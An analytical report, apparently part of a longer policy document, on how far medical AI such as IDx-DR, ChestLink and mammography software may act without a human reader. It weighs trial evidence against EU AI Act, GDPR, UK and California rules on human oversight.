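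Abramoff and colleagues ran the productivity trial at an eye clinic in Bangladesh that had more patients than it could see. They randomised 105 clinic days. On the AI days, eligible patients with a negative result finished their visit without seeing a specialist. The clinic completed 1.59 visits by diabetes patients per specialist hour on those days, 40% more than the 1.14 it completed on the others.

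The specialists did not work any faster. They saw about 1.12 diabetes patients per hour on both kinds of day, based on the trial's totals. The whole gain came from the 331 visits that the software completed alone, which freed places for other patients. A rule requiring a specialist to see each of those 331 patients would have removed it. The clinic did not schedule more treatments per day, so the trial shows an increase in completed visits but not in treatment. It also involved only three specialists. Abràmoff, who is affiliated with the maker, co-authored both this trial and the one in young people.

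### Little use, and a warning from Germany

American health care organisations rarely use the test, despite its authorisation, billing code and favourable trials. *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in the US* (Shah, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) examined the records of almost five million people with diabetes. AI-assisted tests made up 0.09% of eye exams, according to *Doctors rarely use AI assisted screening to detect diabetic retinopathy*.

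*Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*, a review from December 2025, gives a higher figure for AI screening, fewer than 5% of diabetic patients. That appears to be a misreading, because Ophthalmology Times' *Study examines the use of AI based detection of diabetic retinopathy* applies the 5% to eye imaging in general. The maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, but they could still account for a tiny share of all exams. The records end in 2023, so use may have grown since. Still, no federal requirement for a human reader was holding this product back. The researchers pointed instead to awareness, cost-effectiveness and integration into clinics' work.

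The newest performance data come from *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026), which reports on 875 inpatients tested at a hospital in Karlsburg, Germany, in 2020 and 2021. The examiners could not get a picture for 10.5% of them, and the software rejected the pictures of another 26.1%. More than a third of patients therefore got no diagnosis, compared with about 4% in the American trial.

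The two studies are not directly comparable, because the German team used no pupil-widening drops, allowed no retakes after a rejection, and included some children and some patients with already treated eye disease. Even in the American trial, only 64.7% of participants completed the photographs at the first attempt. Retakes and drops accounted for much of the rise to 96%.

Among patients who got a diagnosis, the software rated the disease as more severe than the examining ophthalmologist did in 41% of cases and as less severe in 4.8%. Hunfeld and colleagues consider overrating severity the safer error, though in a busy clinic it would mean many needless referrals. Patients without a result were older on average and had worse sight, so a clinic that treated "no result" as "nothing found" would overlook some of the people most in need of an examination.

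### Insulin pumps and defibrillators

Other medical devices have long acted without a doctor approving each case. An automated insulin system reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts the pump. A clinician prescribes the system and helps choose the settings it works within, but nobody could sensibly approve every adjustment through the day and night.

An automated external defibrillator, the kind found in airports, analyses a collapsed person's heart rhythm and advises a shock only for rhythms that a shock may correct. With many models, a bystander presses the button to deliver it. The bystander is formally a human in the loop, but checks that nobody is touching the patient, not whether the machine's analysis is correct. An implanted defibrillator delivers its shock without anyone pressing a button.

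Both are stronger precedents than IDx-DR for letting a machine act, since IDx-DR only refers people to a specialist. But the reasons for trusting them do not easily apply to eye screening. A patient in cardiac arrest cannot wait for a doctor. The insulin system gets a new reading within minutes and can correct an excessive dose before it does more harm, whereas a missed case of retinopathy may show no sign until the next test. The argument for autonomous eye screening is that many people would otherwise not be examined at all.

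### A fixed device and a general language model

Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020), in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*, argue that regulators should judge the whole system of care, not just the product. They write that even IDx-DR "is not an island". Staff feed it images, doctors react to its results, and insurers decide what to pay for. The German results support this view. One trainee there had 46.9% of patients' images rejected on the first day and none on the fourth, but 18.8% after a break of more than six months.

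The argument applies just as much to a doctor's review, which becomes part of the system when regulators require it and so needs testing too. Gerke and colleagues discuss an alarm for deteriorating patients that a developer improves so that it sounds 15 minutes earlier. Doctors might start to ignore it because the patient still looks well when it sounds. They also imagine a product that regulators approve because a doctor can always overrule it, when in practice insurers pay only for what the software recommends. They conclude that more autonomous software can be *more* predictable, since a regulator can retest it on stored cases without having to guess how doctors will respond.

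Their full approach might require approving software hospital by hospital, which they concede today's regulators cannot do. Smaller steps are realistic, such as periodic retraining, inspections of how clinics use a product, and trials in the settings where it will be used. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026) similarly warns that clearance does not ensure the three FDA-authorised systems are ready for real-world use.

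A general language model lacks most of the limits that made IDx-DR acceptable. The FDA's regulation for retinal software requires accuracy figures across the range of possible outputs. IDx-DR has only two results and a refusal, so its developer could test them all. A model that writes free text about any complaint has no fixed list of outputs to test, and many of its answers can't be checked against an equivalent of the Wisconsin readers. The model may also change often. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024) describes the new study that Digital Diagnostics ran at eight primary care sites when it paired its software with a handheld camera. A company that builds a medical product on another firm's language model may not control when that model is updated.

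The precedent becomes more useful when developers narrow a language model's job. Doctronic's renewal software has nearly as few possible outputs as IDx-DR, and a regulator could demand preset error limits and a trial in which ordinary patients use it. But the software differs from IDx-DR in two ways. It relies on what patients tell it and has no equivalent of IDx-DR's check for blurred photographs. Its renewals also lead to patients taking tablets, whereas a positive result from IDx-DR leads to an examination by a specialist.

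## Reading X-rays and mammograms without a human reader

IDx-DR tests many people whose eyes no specialist would otherwise examine, but chest X-rays and screening mammograms already have human readers. Software that reads these images alone takes over those readers' job, which radiology rules often reserve for humans.

### ChestLink and the normal chest X-ray

The Lithuanian company Oxipit makes ChestLink, software that writes the final report on chest X-rays that show no abnormalities. It is a Class IIb device, the second-highest of the EU's four risk classes. Fischer (2022) reported in *Oxipit scores CE Mark for first autonomous AI application, ChestLink* that the CE mark let Oxipit deploy the software in 32 European countries.

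The official purpose of Oxipit's ChestLink, quoted in Hardian Health's *Autonomous Radiology AI*, is to evaluate a chest X-ray "without the involvement of a radiologist". If the software is highly confident that a film shows no abnormality, it issues the report and the film leaves the radiologists' list. Every other film goes to a radiologist as before, whether the software found something or was unsure. "Normal" is therefore the only conclusion that ChestLink reaches alone. Hardian Health, a consultancy that has Oxipit as a client, says in its article *Clinician in the AI Loop* that people regularly audit a sample of ChestLink's reports, which puts a human on the loop.

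With a stricter threshold for clearing a film as normal, the software misses fewer abnormal films but leaves more normal ones for the radiologist. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which software tuned for autonomous use caught more than 99% of abnormal films but cleared only 28% to 67% of normal ones.

A large British study gives the clearest miss rate for ChestLink. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes how Sonam Vadera and her colleagues compared the software's results with clinicians' reports on 82,761 X-rays. Clinicians had called 37,048 of the X-rays normal, and ChestLink reported 9,821 of those (26.5%) as normal with confidence. It also called 426 X-rays normal that clinicians had reported as abnormal. The researchers judged 15 of these disagreements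 clinically significant, or about one for every 650 normal reports.

Smaller studies found even fewer problems. A Danish group found no major mistake in the films of 1,529 patients, according to AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*. Oxipit (2022) announced that ChestLink had missed no critical finding in 10,000 films from Finnish health centres. But the British team judged the software against the clinicians' reports, so a tumour that both missed would count as agreement.

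Human readers make serious mistakes too. Oxipit's *1 in 552 CXR Studies Feature Clinically Significant Diagnostic Errors* gives an error rate for radiologists that looks slightly worse than ChestLink's. The comparison favors the software, because radiologists read every film and ChestLink reports only those that are easy for it to read. Another Danish study made a fairer comparison by running a different commercial tool on X-rays from 1,961 patients at four hospitals. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays* reports that the tool's rate of critical misses was equal to or lower than the radiologists'.

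ChestLink removes less work than its advertising suggests. Oxipit claimed at launch that it could automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting. In the British study, the 9,821 films were 26.5% of the normal films but only 12% of all films. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* reports a reduction of 8% to 17% in earlier studies and 15% in the hospitals it studied. The reduction depends heavily on the patients. Only 28% of the Danish films were normal, compared with almost half of the Finnish ones, which came from primary care.

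The sample audit is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Suppose a hospital had rechecked 5% of those 9,821 normal reports, or about 490 films. At a rate of about one significant miss per 650 reports, about half of such audits would find none. An audit of this size could show that the software had broken down, perhaps after the hospital bought a new X-ray machine, but could not reliably distinguish a low miss rate from one twice as high.

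### One radiologist or two

European screening programmes usually use *double reading* for mammograms. In Germany, two radiologists read each woman's images independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist and decide whether to recall her for more tests. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. Some of the rest were *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. Interval cancers are the best check on any new way of reading, though some grow so fast that no reader could have seen them at the screening.

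The most direct use of AI is to replace one of the two readers. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women (summarised in Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

The Swedish MASAI trial instead used AI to sort women by risk. Its final paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, covers 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

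Eisemann and colleagues ran the larger German study, PRAIM, in which two radiologists still read every mammogram. For radiologists who chose to use the AI viewer, the software labelled about 57% of examinations "normal" in the worklist. If they cleared an examination that the software had rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the location and prompted them to look again.

| | MASAI, with AI / without | PRAIM, with AI / without |
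|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised trial, Sweden | Observational study, 12 German sites |
| Women analysed | 53,043 / 52,872 | 260,739 / 201,079 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 / 5.0 | 6.7 / 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 22 / 20 (first 80,033 women) | 37.4 / 38.3 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 / 1.76 | Not yet reported in 2025 |
| Reading work | 44% less with AI | No comparison between groups |

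MASAI's detection and workload figures appear in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, its recall rates in *Augmentation or erosion?*, and its interval cancer results in HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). PRAIM's rates are statistically adjusted estimates.

MASAI's main result is that AI-supported reading was *non-inferior* on interval cancers, meaning that the trial ruled out an increase larger than a margin set in advance. The rate was 12% lower with AI (about 82 women against 93), but chance could explain the difference, so AusDoc's headline overstates the result. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports a 16% lower rate of invasive interval cancers, which is encouraging but is based on even fewer women.

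The extra detections are hard to interpret. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 appeared afterwards. Some of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused problems. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes the optimistic view, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

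The same worry is stronger in PRAIM. More than half of the extra detections were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that are confined to the milk ducts and may or may not become dangerous. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could have been due to chance.

PRAIM also had a problem that randomisation would have prevented. Some radiologists read the examinations labelled "normal" in the AI viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest. The researchers had to change their analysis plan to correct for this. The AI group had more recalls than the control group before the correction (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4) and slightly fewer after it. Several alternative analyses supported the corrected figures, but MASAI is the better evidence. Some of PRAIM's authors also work for Vara, which makes the AI software.

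In both studies, at least one human read every mammogram. MASAI supports using one radiologist instead of two for most women, but it is weak evidence for using none, since the remaining radiologist could still catch what the software missed.

### What the law requires and what programmes choose

Under eCFR's *Quality standards*, the US regulations that implement the Mammography Quality Standards Act, everyone who interprets mammograms independently must hold a state licence to practise medicine. The interpreting physician's name must also appear in the report, according to UCLA Health's *Regulations and Standards*. A clinic can therefore use AI to help the physician but not to read mammograms in the physician's place.

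The regulations do let the FDA approve an alternative to one of their standards if it is "at least as effective in assuring quality mammography" (Imaging Technology News, 2018). The alternative is therefore judged by its outcomes, even though the regulations are prescriptive. However, an alternative can replace only a regulation, not the Act behind it, so this route probably could not remove the physician altogether.

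European programmes differ more over the number of readers. According to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, European guidelines recommend double reading. Sweden's programme could send most women in the AI arm of the MASAI trial to a single radiologist, so researchers there could vary double reading. Germany is stricter, and Eisemann and colleagues describe its programme, which uses two independent readers, as based on a binding national guideline. PRAIM fitted within that guideline because the software only assisted the two radiologists.

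A separate body of EU law covers every medical use of X-rays. The radiation-protection directive of 2013 places each exposure under the clinical responsibility of a practitioner, a doctor or other health professional whom national law entitles to take it on. That responsibility includes the clinical evaluation of the result. The directive does not require two readers, and it leaves room for argument about whether a practitioner can be responsible for a film without looking at it. ChestLink's CE mark does not settle that argument, because it concerns the product and not who may carry out the evaluation. (The EU AI Act adds its own oversight duties, which the next section covers.)

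Britain has implemented the same ideas but leaves less room for reading without a human. *The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* does not mention AI, but it requires an employer to ensure that someone records a *clinical evaluation* of each exposure, defined as "interpretation of the information resulting from an exposure, including the outcome and implications". The regulations count software as equipment, and they let the employer allocate the evaluation to entitled "individuals", known as operators, who are responsible for whatever they carry out.

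The wording makes it difficult for a hospital to claim that the radiologist who audits ChestLink's reports is the operator for all of them, because somebody who has looked at one film in twenty has not interpreted the other nineteen. Regulators also take the strict view. The NHS's *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)* tells developers that only trained human operators can be responsible for clinical evaluation. In May 2026, the Care Quality Commission, which enforces the regulations in England, repeated the general principle in *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* that AI can enhance human decision making but not replace it. Nash and colleagues conclude that autonomous reporting is currently illegal in the UK.

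The operator need not be a doctor. The Society of Radiographers' *Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations* notes that radiographers, who usually take the images, may also report them if they have the right training. The regulations require only one recorded evaluation, so they would not stop a breast programme from moving to one trained reader plus AI.

### Do old rules block a tested design?

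The clearest example is Germany, where the guideline requires two radiologists to read each mammogram. A Swedish randomised trial of more than 100,000 women supports AI-supported reading with one radiologist for most examinations. Eisemann and colleagues want guidelines to define when AI-supported reading can replace human double reading. Germany could reasonably ask for a local trial first, since its programme recalls women at nearly twice the Swedish rate. But a rule that capped the rate of missed cancers, without fixing the number of readers, would let a programme switch to one radiologist for most examinations once it had that evidence.

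Britain's bar on ChestLink is a different case. The product is certified, but its published tests compared it with existing reports instead of measuring what happens to patients when no human reads the film. Ministers amended the regulations in 2024, adding software to the definition of equipment and inserting a definition of clinical evaluation. They could have allowed autonomous reporting then but did not.

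There is also a medical reason for that definition. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. A radiologist who reads the request form can suggest one. Software that analyzes only the image can correctly report a normal X-ray and still leave the patient falsely reassured. The doctor who ordered the X-ray might catch this, so a trial should measure how often they do.

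Human reporting has a drawback too, because patients have to wait for it. Nash and colleagues cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. Some of these patients might benefit more from an autonomous report within minutes than from a radiologist's report a month later. Autonomous reporting could also let radiologists reach abnormal films sooner, because they would have fewer normal ones to read. The existing studies show how many films the software could remove from radiologists' workload, but not how much sooner patients would get treatment.

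### The missing test with no reader at all

PRAIM provides the most detailed estimate of what would happen if no radiologist read some women's mammograms. In the AI group, the software labelled 154,891 examinations "normal". Radiologists still recalled 1,905 of these women and found cancer in 20. If the software's label had been final, about 1,885 women would have avoided a false alarm and the programme would have missed 20 cancers at that screening. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that screening in the AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than in the control group, with 15% fewer recalls and 56.7% less reading.

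This was a calculation on completed cases, and the count of 20 may be too low. In the control group, radiologists submitted their reports without the AI viewer, though some may already have seen the software's label in its worklist. They found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software had rated normal, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues think the label may have made some radiologists less careful. The gap proves little because the numbers are small and the groups were not randomly assigned, but it suggests that radiologists in the AI group may not have found every cancer the software missed. A count of interval cancers would help, and the researchers planned to follow the women for two to three years.

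A lower score cutoff for clearing mammograms without a human reader would miss fewer cancers but save less reading. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested two versions of a mammography model in Norway, on a ten-point scale like MASAI's. The older version scored 12.9% of the cancers that screening had found below 10. In MASAI, one radiologist still read examinations with such scores. A programme that cleared all of them automatically would have missed about one in eight of those cancers. The newer version reduced the share to 6.5% but was no better at flagging interval cancers. Because versions differ, a trial of one does not fully establish that the next is safe, and Vara updated PRAIM's AI models three times during the study.

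Nobody knows how radiologists would perform on the cases that remain. Nash and colleagues worry that people who see mostly abnormal X-rays may lose their sense of what normal looks like, and that trainees may never acquire it. They suggest mixing some normal films back into the list, which would use up part of the time saved. They also note that "normal" has no agreed definition. Some studies don't count an X-ray as normal if it shows any old scar or harmless variation, while others accept minor findings, so two products with the same reported accuracy may clear different patients.

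For chest X-rays, a hospital could run a useful trial without leaving any film unread. The software would immediately send out reports on the films it classified as normal, and radiologists would read the same films later without seeing the software's results. This might even satisfy the British regulations, because a human would still record an evaluation of every exposure, though a regulator could object to doctors acting on the software's report before that evaluation. A mammography trial would be harder, because researchers would have to assign low-risk women at random to one reader or none and then wait for interval cancers. If the difference is only one or two missed cancers per 10,000 women, the trial would probably need to be several times the size of MASAI.

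## Human oversight in the EU AI Act and UK device regulation

The European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It requires human oversight of every AI system it classifies as high-risk, a category that includes most diagnostic software. The main provision, Article 14, does not require a doctor to approve each result, although it can look as if it does.

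### How medical software becomes high-risk

*Article 6*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives two conditions. The AI must be a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require a third party to assess the product before sale.

The Medical Device Regulation is on the list. It sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, and its Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. Software in class IIa or higher must pass an assessment by a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a government designates to certify products. Software that suggests a diagnosis will therefore nearly always be high-risk under the AI Act, while a class I app that its maker certifies alone will not. The Act builds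 on the risk class that device law gives a product and does not change it, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

The EU has no equivalent to the US exemption for decision support, which lets software avoid device regulation if a doctor can check its reasoning. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that, under the draft, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk because it does not change the system's purpose. A reviewing doctor might still help a company argue for a lower device class, and Hardian Health complains that manufacturers use clinicians this way. But software that drops from class IIb to IIa is still high-risk.

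The draft guidelines are also tougher on general-purpose chatbots than the American intended-use doctrine is. If a company presents its chatbot as useful for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not help if the company's marketing promotes those uses. However, the guidelines are not binding, and a chatbot would be high-risk under Annex I only if it counted as a medical device.

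### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 14* mainly addresses the *provider*, the company that puts the system on the market. Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of this oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, such as a clinic testing children with software meant for adults.

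Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting. The provider can build the measures into the software, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both.

Paragraph 4 lists five things that the people overseeing the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies them to IDx-DR, the autonomous eye-screening software.

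| What the overseer must be able to do | In a clinic that uses IDx-DR |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults | Know that it missed about one case in eight in its American trial, and notice if it starts to reject far more photographs |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a negative result can be wrong, especially if the patient reports blurred vision |
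| Interpret the output correctly | Avoid reading "no result" as "nothing found", or a negative result as a check for glaucoma |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output | Refer a patient to a specialist despite a negative result |
| Intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt | Stop screening after a fault and send patients to a specialist instead |

The requirement on automation bias is weak. Paragraph 4 requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of this bias, but it does not require anyone to measure how many of the software's errors overseers catch.

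Paragraph 5 covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Users may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, except in some police and border work.

### Approval of each case or power to intervene

Paragraph 5 is the best evidence that Article 14 does not require a human in the loop for medical software. In it, the EU's lawmakers required people to confirm each output, but only for biometric identification. Paragraph 3 supports this reading, since there would be little reason to adjust oversight to a system's autonomy if every system had to wait for approval. The power to "reverse" an output also implies that some outputs will take effect before anyone has looked at them.

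Article 14 is better read as allowing a human on the loop, who monitors the software and can stop it. A stricter reading is possible because paragraph 4 requires that overseers be able to override the system "in any particular situation", and someone who audits one result in twenty has no practical chance to override the other nineteen. But a power to override is different from a duty to examine every case, and the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies everything paragraph 4 lists.

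It remains unclear how much monitoring is enough. If a wrong output could kill a patient before anyone could reverse it, a notified body might reasonably conclude that only approval in advance counts as effective oversight. The European Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A suitable overseer for IDx-DR is hard to find because a family doctor usually cannot tell when a result is wrong. A provider could have an eye specialist regrade a sample of the negative results. Article 14 mentions only "natural persons", not clinicians, and does not require a specialist to read every photograph.

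### The hospital's duties under Article 26

A hospital or clinic that uses the software is a *deployer*. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions. After a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities.

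The hospital must also follow the provider's instructions for use. If these require a doctor to confirm every result, the hospital is legally required to arrange that, although Article 14 itself does not require it. Manufacturers can therefore create a human-in-the-loop rule for their own products. Hardian Health says manufacturers often leave the doctor's role vague, so it is unclear whether the doctor should rely on the output or first assess the patient independently.

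Hospitals must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Six months would be too short for eye screening, because a patient with a negative result is not due for another test for a year. If the clinic had deleted its logs by then, it could not trace a missed case.

Article 26 of the Act imposes a separate duty to tell people that an AI system is making or assisting a decision about them, but only for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The article therefore gives most patients no right to know that a certified device produced their diagnosis.

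### High-risk duties from 2027 and 2028

None of these high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* confirms that the later date covers medical devices. The earlier date may apply to software for triaging emergency patients, because Annex III lists that use.

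A company that lawfully sells at least one unit of a model before August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include software for public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption has no end date for systems sold to other buyers, so a company may have a reason to keep selling an old version even when a newer one is more accurate.

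### The proposed revision of device law

Device makers wanted more than a delay. The Omnibus kept medical devices in Section A of Annex I but moved machinery to Section B, where almost none of the AI Act applies directly and the sector's own law has to supply the safeguards. The trade association MedTech Europe objected in its *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) that its members would have to comply with two parallel sets of rules.

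The Omnibus lets the European Commission limit duties in the AI Act where a product law already gives equivalent protection. The human oversight duty in Article 14 is not an obvious candidate for such a limit, since the Medical Device Regulation has no article on human oversight.

A separate proposal from December 2025 would revise the Medical Device Regulation and move medical devices to Section B. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains that the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, would then no longer apply to them directly. The proposal would also put some software in a lower risk class, according to Mondaq's *MDR/IVDR*. Software that fell to class I would no longer need a notified body or count as high-risk.

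In March 2026, while that proposal was pending, members of the European Parliament were about to decide on amendments to the Omnibus that would also have moved medical devices to Section B. The campaign group Health Action International criticised the amendments in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), warning that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose any meaningful obligations. That would be true if nothing replaced Article 14, but for machinery, the Omnibus requires the European Commission to write equivalent requirements into the sector's own rules by August 2028.

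The European Parliament's health committee wants something similar for medicine. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026. The position would remove duplicate requirements and have the European Commission write rules for AI devices through *delegated acts*, which the Commission adopts under powers a law gives it. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices.

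This is not yet law. According to a note from the Council of the European Union (2026), Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, and the Council, which represents national governments, must also agree. If the committee's approach is adopted, the EU could change oversight rules for medical AI without amending the AI Act. That would make the rules easier to update as evidence arrives but also easier to weaken.

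### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision can use health data only if the patient gives explicit consent or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards in either case. A patient who has consented can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

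When IDx-DR gives a positive result, a specialist examines the patient before any treatment, so the software does not decide on treatment alone. A negative result that sends someone away for a year looks more like a solely automated decision, though its effect may not be significant enough for the rules on such decisions to apply. To avoid the problem, a clinic could ask for explicit consent. It could not rely on a doctor who signs results without looking at them, because European data-protection authorities do not accept a token gesture as human involvement in the decision.

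Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at Université Grenoble Alpes, suggests in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that organisations planning oversight can draw on the GDPR. But Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether people can supervise the system as a whole, while Article 22 of the GDPR gives individual patients a say in whether a machine alone makes decisions about them.

### The UK's product-by-product approach

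The EU AI Act does not apply to devices sold in Great Britain, where the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices. British device law has no counterpart to Article 14. In 2024 the MHRA opened the AI Airlock, a *regulatory sandbox* in which it works with companies to test how device rules should apply to their AI products. Hardian Health says the programme is exploring whether an AI output biases the clinician who reviews it.

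The MHRA also set up a National Commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare in September 2025 to advise it on a new framework. The agency can therefore decide how much autonomy to allow before it writes any general oversight rule.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to use, has already considered an autonomous product. DERM, made by Skin Analytics, analyses magnified photographs of moles and other skin lesions from people referred for suspected cancer. It can clear a lesion as harmless without a second opinion from a dermatologist. In 2025 NICE conditionally recommended DERM for NHS use for three years while hospitals collect more evidence. NICE can reconsider the recommendation based on that evidence.

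DERM can work this way partly because it uses ordinary light. Radiation-protection law stops British hospitals from letting ChestLink report X-rays on its own, but it does not cover photographs of skin. The different treatment of the two products is therefore weak evidence of which is safer.

Hardian Health cites Skin Analytics as proof that a manufacturer can claim clinicians may rely directly on its software if the manufacturer accepts a heavier burden of evidence. A product-by-product approach suits such claims because the evidence for each covers one task in one group of patients.

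### Device rules and AI agents

That approach is harder with an AI agent, in which a language model directs other tools, such as image analysis, clinical guidelines and patient records, to complete a series of tasks. Oscar Freyer and colleagues at TUD Dresden University of Technology argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that device rules in Europe and the United States fit these agents badly. According to Today Headline, they reasoned that regulators designed the rules for narrow products that keep a human in charge and don't change after they go on sale.

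They are right about scope and change. A notified body can test eye-screening software on photographs with known answers, but an agent may take thousands of different routes through a patient's care. Human oversight is less of a legal barrier than their argument suggests, since the FDA authorised IDx-DR to work without a reviewing doctor and Article 14 permits oversight through monitoring. The Omnibus lists "Agentic AI" among the technologies that notified bodies can apply to assess, but the listing doesn't give them a method for testing agents.

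Agents also make Article 14's safe halt harder to achieve. Suppose an agent is replacing one blood-pressure drug with another, and someone presses the stop button after it has cancelled the first prescription but before it has issued the second. The patient would be left without either drug. The provider would need to define a safe stopping point for each stage of the work.

Freyer and colleagues propose changes over three periods:

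- In the short term, regulators could choose not to enforce some device requirements, or classify certain medical systems as something other than devices.
- In the medium term, companies could join *voluntary alternative pathways*, alongside adaptive rules under which regulators rely less on approval before sale and more on data from actual use. A company that misbehaved could be sent back to the ordinary route.
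- In the long term, agents could go through structured training, as medical professionals do, and gain autonomy only after they had shown that they perform safely.

Freyer and colleagues consider the medium-term options the most realistic. The short-term ones would get agents to patients sooner, but they would remove checks from software that is harder to test than existing devices. They object to sandboxes such as the Airlock because each one takes too much of a regulator's time and money for sandboxes to be used widely. The same objection applies to their preferred pathways, because a regulator that approves agents on less evidence before sale needs enough staff to examine the data afterwards and withdraw an unsafe product quickly.

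## Laws that reserve clinical decisions for a licensed human

Article 14 of the EU AI Act allows software to act while people monitor it. Several American states and China have adopted narrower, firmer rules that reserve a particular decision or task for a licensed person, however well the software performs. These rules differ in what they reserve, and one of the California laws often grouped with them requires no human review.

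### Insurers' refusals and patient messages in California

American health insurers often require advance approval for a scan, drug or operation, and they may refuse to pay if they judge it medically unnecessary. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), an insurer's software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. The law took effect in 2025, on 1 January according to the law firm Fenwick's summary, *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*.

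Suppose a doctor requests an MRI and the insurer's software finds the request does not meet the criteria. The insurer must pass the case to a qualified person, who has up to five business days to decide once the necessary information arrives, or 72 hours if the patient faces a serious and imminent threat. If that person denies the request, the letter to the doctor must include their name and direct telephone number. The state regulator can impose administrative penalties on a health plan that breaks these rules, and a wilful violation is a crime.

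The statute's list of forbidden acts doesn't include approving a request. The next sentence is broader, but refers back to an older provision that restricts only refusals and modifications. So the law most likely allows software to approve the scan without a human. This makes sense because a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal saves it money and may leave the patient untreated. But the human reviewer also works for the insurer, and the law sets no minimum time for looking at a case.

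California's SB 1120 is a law about insurers. It would not stop a clinic from letting software choose a drug, though other laws might. The promise in a press release on the State Senate's website that under the bill "the human element will always determine" patients' treatment is therefore an overstatement.

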